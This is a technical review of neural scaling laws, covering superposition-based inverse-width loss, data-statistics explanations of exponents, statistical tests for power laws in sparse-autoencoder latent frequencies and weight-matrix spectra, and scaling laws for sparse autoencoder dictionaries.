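Guo and colleagues derived a 1/m loss above the critical width using an approximation that assumed all features were equally common. When they extended it to unequal frequencies, it predicted no change in the loss at large widths, but the loss in trained networks went down. They had to add a correction for the extra room that common features take up.

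### Fits to language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, represented by its row in the output matrix, called the language model head. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's vector had a clearly non-zero length, even though there were far more tokens than dimensions, and they took this as evidence of strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, well below 1.5. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, but Liu and colleagues did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

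They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^k + constant.

The fit used the same C and k for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text, for a total of 18 parameters. It gave k = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, the width exponent comes from a published fit. Parameter count N grows with width m as m^2.52, and loss falls as N^(−0.35), which gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1 but about two standard errors below it.

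Neither fit isolates width, because the wider models in these families are also deeper. If depth grows in proportion to width, a loss that falls as one over depth is indistinguishable from one that falls as one over width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing also adds loss, and that they don't know how this loss depends on depth. They argue that designers choose shapes that roughly balance it with the loss from limited width, so both should fall at a similar rate. That would explain the exponent, but not how much of the loss comes from overlaps. They also did not study why language models end up in strong superposition without anything that pulls their vectors towards length 1.

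### Random directions overlap just as much

The measured overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because a language model head filled with random numbers would show the same 1/m scaling before any training. If u and w are random unit vectors in m dimensions, we can rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, which makes the inner product u·w the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is exactly 1/m.

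Training could not have pushed the overlaps much below those of random directions either. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is 0.000224 (the Welch bound), and random directions give 0.000244. The measured overlaps could have differed much from the random value only if the vectors had bunched together, so the measurement rules out severe bunching and little else.

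This is consistent with the theory, which holds that geometry forces the overlaps to shrink whatever the training does. But evidence for the theory then has to come from a link between overlaps and loss. In the toy networks, Liu and colleagues found that overlaps among the most strongly represented features usually varied less in size than those among random vectors, so training had organised them. The same comparison for language models would be more informative than the average overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not show why loss falls in the network as a whole. They propose testing whether interference predicts how loss changes with width or feature statistics.

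Superposition is not the only proposed explanation for an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues cite earlier theories in which loss falls as 1/m because a wide network averages out the noise of many units that do the same job. They consider those theories relevant mainly to networks with more parameters than the data require.

Overlaps of 1/m also don't guarantee a loss of 1/m. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a network that predicts the next word from the current one. Each word has a fixed random vector with m entries, and training adjusts only a linear map from these vectors to predictions. With plenty of data, the loss in excess of an unrestricted model's is proportional to m·ν, where ν is the solution of

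m = Σ p_i / (p_i + ν).

Each term of the sum is near 1 for words with frequencies far above ν and near 0 for words with frequencies far below it. So m is roughly the number of words the model handles well, and ν is roughly the frequency of the m-th most common word. If frequencies fall as i^(−a) with a greater than 1, ν falls as m^(−a), so m·ν falls as m^(−(a−1)). The exponent is the same as for weak superposition, even though here every word has a vector and the vectors overlap. If a is below 1, the loss barely falls until m is a sizeable fraction of the vocabulary. Enoch and Dohmatob measured a at about 0.94 in two collections of English text, and experiments on both closely matched the predicted curves.

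The difference probably arises because this model has no nonlinear step after the readout. In the toy model, the ReLU and its bias remove most of the small errors caused by overlaps, whereas a linear map keeps them all, and they add up over the vocabulary. The inverse-width law therefore seems to require a suitable nonlinearity as well as small overlaps.

### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument from width to the whole loss. They propose

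L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where τ is training time (the learning rate added up over all steps) and ℓ is the number of layers. In their view, generic mechanisms fix the three exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients c. In their terms, current language models form one universality class.

The width term comes from superposition. The depth term is based on *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which reports that loss in language models falls as 1/ℓ, probably because many layers do nearly the same job and their errors average out. If the layers were small steps along one smooth path, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. The time term comes from the softmax. When the right answer is nearly certain, the softmax can approach the target only slowly, and its gradients shrink as the loss shrinks. With an exponent of 1/3,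 the rate of improvement is proportional to the fourth power of the remaining loss. Halving that loss takes 8 times the total training time, and further progress is then 16 times slower.

The formula leads to predictions about the best shape for a model. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Minimising c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ for a fixed number of parameters gives

m/ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ),

so width and depth should grow in proportion. Both then grow as N^(1/3), and the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's 0.35. If loss also falls as D^(−1/3), the best use of a computing budget makes it fall as the budget to the power −1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data by a different method and got an exponent of 0.16, close to 1/6.

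The evidence is strongest for training time. Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Width and depth are harder to test. In their main fits they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted the coefficients, which shows that the formula is consistent with the data but not that other exponents would fit worse. Excluding the two smallest Pythia models left them six to determine c_m, c_ℓ and L₀, and they describe this part as less conclusive. In another family, Farseer, depth is exactly proportional to width, so they could not separate the two coefficients.

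Superposition can also occur with a different time exponent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a small network to imitate a fixed one after compressing the input along random overlapping directions. Without compression, the time exponent depended on the data and could be as low as 0.09. With compression, it was about 1 for every data distribution they tried. This supports the idea that superposition can make an exponent insensitive to data, but this exponent is about three times the one Liu and Gore propose for language models. The small network has no softmax, and Liu and Gore cite the result as preliminary evidence that other universality classes exist.

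### Exponents from the statistics of text

Most earlier theories attribute the exponents to the data. Linear models first learn the patterns that explain the most variance in a dataset. In natural images and text, the variance a pattern explains often falls as a power of its rank. Larger models and longer training runs capture more of these patterns, and the loss is the total variance of the rest. The calculation is the same as for weak superposition, with variances in place of frequencies. If it also describes large nonlinear networks, any sufficiently flexible architecture should get similar exponents from the same data. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, but that current theory only partly explains why.

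If this account is right, a power law in the loss is weak evidence of how well a network represents anything. In 2022, Maloney, Roberts and Sully derived scaling laws for a model whose features are random and never change during training, so loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns no useful features of its own. Their model would produce the same loss curve for any dataset with the same variances, whether or not the data contained grammar or meaning.

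These theories had not predicted the exponent of a modern language model from a real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so for the amount of training data, using two measured properties of the text:

- Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ).

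In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can detect the link between tokens n apart only if n^(−β) exceeds this noise. The longest usable distance is therefore

n* ~ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at n*, which gives

L − L₀ ~ (n*)^(−γ) ~ P^(−γ/(2β)).

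More data thus helps mainly by letting the model use a longer stretch of preceding text. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, doubling that stretch takes about 3.4 times the data.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on both datasets and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range tested. The theory also makes a more detailed prediction, that the learning curves for different context lengths n will fall on a single curve when P is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. The measured curves did so, and for the GPT-2-style models the match visibly worsened when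 β was set outside its measured range.

The formula has no free parameters, but the measurements involved some choices. Long contexts are too varied to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. On WikiText, correlations fall in two stages, and the researchers used the first, which extends to about 32 tokens. Their models learned to use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models are trained on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

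Architecture still matters in this theory. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail because they would not learn quickly enough within the usable distance. They speculate that a broad class of deep networks shares an exponent that depends on the dataset. In Liu and Gore's universality class, by contrast, the exponents are the same for a wide range of datasets.

### Experiments that change the data

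Cagnetta and colleagues predict that ten times the data will cut the reducible loss by 35 per cent on TinyStories and 28 per cent on WikiText, while Liu and Gore predict a cut of 54 per cent on any text. Liu and Gore suggest that both views can be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become sharper and the exponent rises to 1/3.

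The problem with this reconciliation is that if shortages of data and training time each add their own term to the loss, the data term should eventually dominate because it falls more slowly. Part of the gap may instead come from curve fitting. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the learning curves by rescaling the loss without subtracting an irreducible part, and the Pythia example shows that this choice can change an exponent by a factor of two.

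The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the training data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with randomly drawn links, so neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law, which fitted much better than an exponential curve. They then trained similar networks on increasingly realistic language, starting with text in which each word depends only on the one before.

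| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| random walks on a graph of 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| text from word-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| natural text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The random-walk results count against the claim that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. In the language experiments, the exponent for model size halves as the text becomes more realistic, which is evidence against a fixed exponent. Natural text gave an exponent of 0.5, or 0.35 with a different training set-up, and both are lower than an inverse-width law would give. With about 50,000 tokens and only two layers, most of the parameters are in the token vectors at widths m up to about 2,000. The parameter count N then grows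 between m and m^1.5, so the law would give a size exponent between 0.67 and 1. Liu and Gore can reply that their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, and two-layer networks are far from that.

Other interventions also suggest that data matter. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) found that loss fell faster when the frequencies in artificial data fell more steeply, for values of a between 1.3 and 2.1. But Liu and colleagues also found that the data affect the exponent when a is above 1.5, which covers much of that range. Han, Ziyin and colleagues found in *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) that scaling laws stay the same when a transformation of the data loses no information and change predictably when it does. When they added noise to time series, they predicted the new data exponents to within 3 per cent.

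An experiment to separate the two views on training data would have to vary the number of different tokens and the number of training steps independently. In ordinary training, models see each text about once, so both numbers grow together. Liu and Gore think that training is limited mainly by steps, so repeating a sufficiently large and varied text should keep lowering the loss, with the same exponent of 1/3 on TinyStories and WikiText. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, repetition does not reduce the sampling noise that hides long-range correlations, so the loss should level off at a value that depends on the number of different tokens, with an exponent of 0.185 on one dataset and 0.141 on the other.

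The inverse-width law needs a separate experiment. Researchers would train models of many widths to saturation, all at the same large depth, on several versions of a corpus with different statistics. If the exponent stayed near 1 and only the coefficient changed, the corpus statistics could not be setting the exponent. Researchers could then push the token vectors closer together at a constant width and check whether the loss rises by the amount expected from the extra overlap.

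## Power laws in feature frequencies and how to test them

Some theories of how loss falls with width assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−a). Under weak superposition, the exponent a determines the exponent of the loss. Researchers can't count a language model's features directly, but they can count how often each latent of a sparse autoencoder is active. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, all trained on the second layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They measured the latents on 100,000 tokens of new text and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the values for each autoencoder.

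| Quantity | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| how often a latent is active | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.868 to 0.887 |
| mean squared activation of a latent | −1.03 to −1.27 | 0.741 to 0.857 |
| eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix | −0.54 to −0.72 | 0.916 to 0.922 |

R² is the share of variation the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Peter and Søgaard consider the consistency across sizes strong evidence for what they call the dictionary power law. However, the activation frequencies follow the line only in the middle of the ranking, and the rarest latents are active much less often than the line predicts.

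The power law must also fail for the most common latents. In the largest autoencoder, 256 latents are active on every token, so the frequencies of all 65,536 latents add up to 256. If frequency were proportional to one over rank throughout, the most common latent would need a frequency of about 22, but no latent can be active more than once per token. The power law can therefore begin no earlier than about rank 30. If it began there, the rarest latent would still be active on about 45 of the 100,000 tokens, so the drop in frequency among the rarest latents is unlikely to be sampling noise. The drop may come from the features themselves or from the autoencoder, which is trained on few examples of any rare feature.

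Other papers report similar patterns. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) counted how many images activate each latent of an autoencoder for an image model. Across seven image collections, straight-line fits gave exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 in magnitude, with an R² between 0.917 and 0.973. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided tokens among latents in the proportions of Zipf's law, which preserved over 10 per cent more of the language model's performance than dividing them equally. This suggests that some latents should be much more common than others, but many other unequal distributions might also have beaten equal shares. The paper also suggests that latents that are strongly active early in training receive the most gradient signal and improve fastest. If so, training the autoencoder could itself produce some of the inequality.

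Researchers already rely on power laws in feature frequencies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, uses Zipf-like frequencies by default. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes a power law to derive how the number of features an autoencoder learns depends on the size of its dictionary.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

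A high R² is only weak evidence for a power law, although a low one can rule it out, because many other distributions also look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) finds the log-normal distribution especially hard to tell apart from a power law. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when the quantity is the product of many independent factors. Feature frequencies could plausibly arise this way. For example, the frequency of "a French sentence about tax law" is the share of text that is in French, times the share of French text that is about law, times the share of that legal text that is about tax.

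The log-normal density is

f(x) ∝ (1/x)·exp[−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)],

where μ is the average of ln x and σ is its standard deviation. On logarithmic axes its slope at x is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ².

A power law has the same slope everywhere, while a log-normal gets steadily steeper. If σ is large, though, it does so very slowly. For σ = 3 the slopes are:

| x as a multiple of the median | Slope |
|---|---|
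| 1 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −1.26 |
| 100 | −1.51 |
| 1,000 | −1.77 |
| 10,000 | −2.02 |

Over the first two decades above the median (a decade is a factor of ten), the best-fitting straight line through this curve has a slope of −1.26 and an R² of 0.997. Someone who saw only this range would probably report a power law with that exponent. A straight-line fit over four decades still has an R² of 0.992.

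A straight line also fits plots of frequency against rank fairly well even when the frequencies don't follow a power law, because ranking puts the values in descending order and the curve can never rise. If the frequencies of a very large dictionary followed an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, a line fitted to all the latents would have a slope of −1 and an R² of 0.61. For log-normal frequencies, R² would be 0.82, whatever the value of σ. If Peter and Søgaard fitted their lines to all the latents, their R² values of 0.87 to 0.89 are only a little higher than a log-normal would give.

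### From ranks to densities

Statistical tests of power laws usually apply to the density of a quantity, which describes how many latents have a frequency near x. The two descriptions have different exponents. If the latent at rank r has frequency x = A·r^(−s), then the number of latents with a frequency of at least x is

r = (A/x)^(1/s).

The density is the rate at which this number falls as x increases, which is proportional to x^(−α) with

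α = 1 + 1/s.

The rank exponents of 1.00 and 1.20 for Gemma's latents correspond to density exponents of 2.00 and 1.83. For image latents, rank exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 correspond to density exponents from 1.83 down to 1.43. A steeper line on the rank plot therefore means a smaller density exponent and a heavier tail, so the most common latents account for more of the total.

The two plots also run in opposite directions, with rare latents on the right of a rank plot and common latents on the right of a density plot, where statisticians look for a heavy tail. The usual test examines only values above a lower cutoff, so the common latents could pass the test for a power law while the cutoff excludes the sharp drop that Peter and Søgaard found among the rare ones.

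Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) showed in *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* that the result of testing for a power law can depend on whether one tests word ranks or the distribution of word counts. They drew a million artificial words from an exact power law with a rank exponent of 1.2. When they tested the ranks, the method wrongly rejected the power law at every cutoff, because ranks are assigned after the sample is drawn, so rare words end up in the wrong order or do not appear at all. When they tested the distribution of word counts, the method accepted a power law with an exponent of 1.86 ± 0.01, close to the true value of 1.833.

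### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Clauset and colleagues combined existing techniques into a procedure that estimates a power law's exponent, checks whether the power law is plausible and compares it with other distributions.

The estimate uses maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. If a power law holds above a cutoff x_min, and n observations x_i lie above it, the logarithm of their probability is

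n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the estimate

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

with a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n. For example, if 2,500 latents lie above the cutoff and the average of ln(x_i/x_min) is 1, the exponent is 2.00 ± 0.02. For whole numbers, such as counts of activations, replacing x_min with x_min − ½ makes the formula accurate to about 1 per cent once x_min is 6 or more.

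Fitting a line can be much less accurate than maximum likelihood. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen drew samples of 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to the logarithms of the histogram gave 1.59 on average, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50. Fitting a line to a rank plot is more accurate. In a similar simulation by Clauset and colleagues, this gave 2.57, but the standard formula put the error at only 0.006, less than a tenth of the actual error. The slopes reported for autoencoders may therefore be roughly right, but their usual error bars would be far too narrow.

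The cutoff has to come from the data as well. If it is too low, the fit includes values that do not follow a power law, and if it is too high, it wastes data. For each possible cutoff, the procedure fits a power law and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|,

where S(x) is the cumulative distribution of the observations above the cutoff and P(x) is that of the fitted power law. It then picks the cutoff with the smallest D. In simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations above the cutoff.

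Even the best-fitting power law may fit badly. The test for this uses many artificial datasets. Their values are drawn at random from either the fitted power law or the real observations below the cutoff, with probabilities that match the shares of real data above and below the cutoff. Fitting a new power law to each artificial dataset gives a new D, and the p-value is the fraction of these that exceed the D for the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and about 2,500 artificial datasets determine p to within 0.01. A high p-value is only weak support, because small samples pass too easily. With 100 observations, the test typically fails to reject a power law even when the data come from an exponential distribution.

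The last step compares the power law with other distributions fitted to the same observations:

| Distribution | Density, up to a constant | Shape on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| power law | x^(−α) | straight |
| log-normal | (1/x)·exp[−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)] | bends steadily |
| stretched exponential | x^(β−1)·exp(−λx^β) | bends more and more sharply |
| truncated power law | x^(−α)·exp(−λx) | nearly straight, then drops |

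For each rival, one adds up the differences in log-probability,

R = Σ [ln p_power(x_i) − ln p_rival(x_i)].

R is positive when the power law fits better than the rival and negative when it fits worse. Since R varies by chance, a second p-value shows whether its sign is reliable, and here a small p-value means that it is. The truncated power law needs a slightly different test because it includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0, so it always fits at least as well. The test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

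Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. They firmly ruled out a power law for seven, including earthquakes, wildfires and the wealth of the richest Americans. Among the other 17, they found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. The book has 18,855 different words, about 3,000 of which lie above the cutoff. The density exponent is 1.95 ± 0.02, and the p-value is 0.49. Even for these word frequencies, the comparison with a log-normal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The evidence was reliably against the log-normal for only one of the 24 datasets, the sizes of files sent over the web.

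### Testing a curve

The procedure tests what distribution a set of values comes from, such as the frequencies of latents. It doesn't apply to a curve such as loss against width, where the experimenter chooses the widths and measures one loss at each, so there is no distribution of widths to explain. Regression is the right tool for such a curve, but R² can stay high even when the fit leaves out the irreducible loss. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent for the Pythia models.

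Suppose the true loss is 2 + 100/m, where m is the model's width, so the part that depends on width has an exponent of −1. At widths of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, the loss is 2.2, 2.1, 2.05 and 2.025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of loss and width has an R² of 0.93, but its slope is −0.04 instead of −1. It predicts a loss of 1.80 at a width of 64,000, where the true value is 2.002. A researcher can detect this error by including a constant in the formula, comparing other formulas, and leaving the largest models out of the fit to see which formula predicts their loss. Distributions have no equally simple check, because a larger sample adds rare and common latents at the same time.

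### The dispute over scale-free networks

One can object that the Clauset procedure demands too much, since no finite system follows a power law exactly. Network scientists have argued about this for years. They study networks of nodes joined by links, such as websites joined by hyperlinks. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported this pattern in three very different networks and explained it by the tendency of new nodes to attach to nodes that already have many links.

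In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested 928 network datasets with the Clauset procedure. Only 4 per cent met their strictest criteria, and 49 per cent showed no evidence of being scale-free even by the weakest. The log-normal fitted reliably better than the power law in 48 per cent of datasets and reliably worse in 12 per cent.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, had replied to an earlier version of this paper that real data are never pure power laws, just as objects on earth never move exactly as Newton's laws describe motion without friction. Even the degrees in Barabási and Albert's own model are not an exact power law. Voitalov and colleagues allow any distribution of the form

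P(k) = ℓ(k)·k^(−γ),

where k is the degree and ℓ(k) is a function that changes very slowly for large k, such as a logarithm. By this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined had power-law degrees.

Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no finite sample can refute the more generous definition, because it concerns only the limit as k goes to infinity and allows the distribution any shape below any finite value of k. They estimated the exponent with three methods and classified a network's distribution as a power law when all three estimates were below 5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Newton's laws are easier to test because physicists can calculate the effect of friction separately and check it. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, sees two camps, one that treats scale-free networks as ideal, infinite objects and one that treats them as real, finite ones.

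Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, found a way to make the idea of an infinite limit testable. If a network departs from a power law only because it is finite, the departure should depend on its size in a specific way. The proportion of nodes with degree k or more in a network of N nodes should be

P(k, N) = k^(−γ)·f(k·N^d),

where d is negative and f is the same function for every N. (This γ is one less than the exponent of Voitalov and colleagues, because it describes a cumulative proportion.) Multiplying P by k^γ and plotting it against k·N^d should put networks of all sizes on a single curve. Serafino and colleagues created smaller versions of about 200 networks by keeping a quarter, half or three quarters of the nodes at random. Many networks passed, including networks of interacting proteins and of hyperlinks, while transport,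 infrastructure and social networks often deviated. Their method could also tell power laws from log-normals.

This version of the objection is more useful than a general appeal to imperfection because it predicts how the imperfections change with size. The same reasoning applies outside neural networks. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026), which covers dozens of datasets from different fields, derives Zipf's law from components whose underlying rates have a heavy-tailed distribution, but notes that such a tail must eventually end. A drop at one end of a frequency plot is therefore not enough to refute a power law, but attributing the drop to finite size requires showing that it moves as the system grows.

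### Heavy tails in trained weight matrices

Researchers have also reported power laws in networks' parameters. The parameters that connect one layer to the next form a weight matrix W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW describe how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions. If W is a large square matrix of independent random numbers, each with variance one over the width, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and nearly all of them lie between 0 and a sharp upper edge at 4. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that in trained networks, many eigenvalues form a long tail far above the edge a random matrix would have. They fitted a power law to each layer's tail by maximum likelihood, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to choose where the tail begins.

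According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, training builds strong correlations into the weights, and these correlations limit overfitting without any explicit constraint. The theory predicts that better models generally have heavier tails, meaning smaller exponents. Researchers can therefore use the exponents to compare the quality of trained models without any training or test data, and to look for badly trained layers. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) describes the tails as unusually strong indicators of model quality, but this assessment is not independent, because Mahoney also co-developed the theory.

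The success of these predictions does not show that the tails are power laws, because the fitted exponent summarizes how heavy a tail is and could rank models just as well if the true distribution were log-normal. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that log-normals and truncated power laws can be indistinguishable from power laws in practice, and they cite work from 2023 in which truncated power laws described weight matrices better.

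The number of eigenvalues also limits how precisely the exponent can be estimated. A matrix of width 4,096 has 4,096 eigenvalues. If a tenth of them lie in the tail and the exponent is 3, the standard error is about 0.1, so small differences between layers could be noise. Both this standard error and Clauset's p-values are calculated as if the observations were independent, but the eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to repel one another.

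The word "universality" is also questionable. In physics, systems in the same universality class share the same exponents, but the exponents of weight matrices differ between models, and the theory uses these differences to rank the models. The presence of a heavy tail does seem to recur across networks.

Hodgkinson and colleagues compare several explanations for the tails. They reject two because the individual entries of trained weight matrices are not heavy-tailed. The first is that the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed because the entries are independent and heavy-tailed. The second, which they reject in its current form, is that each training step multiplies the previous state by a random factor, and power laws appear close to the point of instability. A third explanation is that networks inherit the tails from correlations in the data. The data clearly matter, but if they were the only cause,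 different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents, and they don't.

Their own model combines the data with the network's structure. It treats training as a compromise between lowering the loss and staying close to the random starting state, with a temperature that sets the balance. From this they derive an approximate probability density for matrices M that describe a trained network's features, such as the similarities between its activations on different inputs:

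q(M) ∝ (det M)^(−α)·exp[−β·tr(ΣM^(−1))]·π(M),

where det is the determinant, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, π(M) is the density before training, α and β are positive constants, and Σ depends on the labels the network has to learn. A further parameter, κ, controls how strongly the eigenvalues repel one another. More structure in the matrix means a smaller κ and a heavier tail, even if no individual entry is unusually large. Three things contribute to the tail in this model: complex correlations in the data, a lower temperature during training, and eigenvectors that are less random.

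The model predicts truncated power laws for weight matrices. For feature matrices, it predicts a power law among the large eigenvalues and a specific curve near zero. Hodgkinson and colleagues found that curve in three image-recognition networks. This is better evidence than another straight line on a log-log plot, because the data could have contradicted it. However, the model idealises training and does not follow gradient descent through a real architecture. A Clauset-style comparison can test its prediction for weight matrices. If a pure power law fitted large, well-trained matrices as well as a truncated one, there would be no evidence for the predicted cutoff.

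### Testing the frequencies of latents

Researchers have applied part of the Clauset procedure to weight matrices, but nobody appears to have published the full procedure for SAE latent frequencies. The evidence for a power law in those frequencies consists of slopes, R² values and the comparison with equal shares. The pattern is best described as an empirical regularity in which a few latents are very common, most are rare, and a log-log plot of frequency against rank is roughly straight in the middle.

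The test would be easy to run, since an autoencoder with 65,536 latents supplies more than three times as many values as *Moby-Dick* has different words. The fitted distributions would need an upper limit, because no frequency can exceed 1. The test would also have to account for dependence between the frequencies, because only a fixed number of latents can be active on each token. Training several autoencoders with different random starting values would show how much the results vary.

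Finite-size scaling could show whether the drop among rare latents comes from the limited size of the dictionary. If it does, the drop should move to higher ranks as the dictionary grows, and the rescaled curves should coincide. Peter and Søgaard's three autoencoders are almost suitable for this test because they have the same ratio of active to total latents. However, the curves can coincide only if they share an exponent, and the fitted lines became slightly less steep as the dictionaries grew. This might be a side effect of fitting straight lines to bent curves, or it might reflect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific and rarer ones. If splitting is the cause, the exponent depends on the dictionary at least as much as on the language model.

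The exact distribution matters more for some uses than for others. *Visual Words Meet BM25* uses the frequencies to give rare latents more weight in image searches, and any distribution with a few common latents and many rare ones would justify that. Theories of width scaling, however, depend on the exponent a. Under weak superposition the loss exponent is a − 1, so the range of 1.00 to 1.20 for Gemma's latents gives a predicted loss exponent anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The prediction also depends on the rare features, whose measured frequencies fall below the line and which the Clauset procedure would discard. Testing these theories therefore requires fitting the lower end of the distribution separately, using enough text to count the rarest latents reliably.

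## Scaling laws for sparse autoencoder dictionaries

In 2024 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found that a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing a model's representations falls roughly as a power law as its dictionary or the compute used to train it grows. Work from 2025 and 2026 makes it harder to interpret this as a law about the features inside language models, because the exponent changes from layer to layer and two dictionaries with similar errors can consist largely of different latents.

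### Latents, sparsity and compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This let them vary the number of latents, n, separately from the number active at once, k. They measured the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the error from always guessing the average representation. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained until the error levelled off, they fitted

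L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−s(k)) + B(k),

where A(k) = 0.61·k^0.26, s(k) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k and B(k) = 0.27·k^(−0.085). The first term is a power law in the number of latents, and its exponent s grows with k. The second is an irreducible error, the counterpart of L₀ in the scaling laws for language models. The formula gives:

| k | Exponent s | Error, 1 million latents | Error, 16 million latents | Irreducible error |
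|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128. At 16 million latents, at least two thirds of the error is irreducible. Gao and colleagues had not expected an irreducible term, but including one improved the fit substantially. They suggest that representations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the layer.

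In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a computing budget between more latents and longer training, using a four-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their loss combined the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total strength of the active latents. With the best division of each budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used the fits to plan a dictionary of 34 million latents, alongside smaller ones of 1 million and 4 million.

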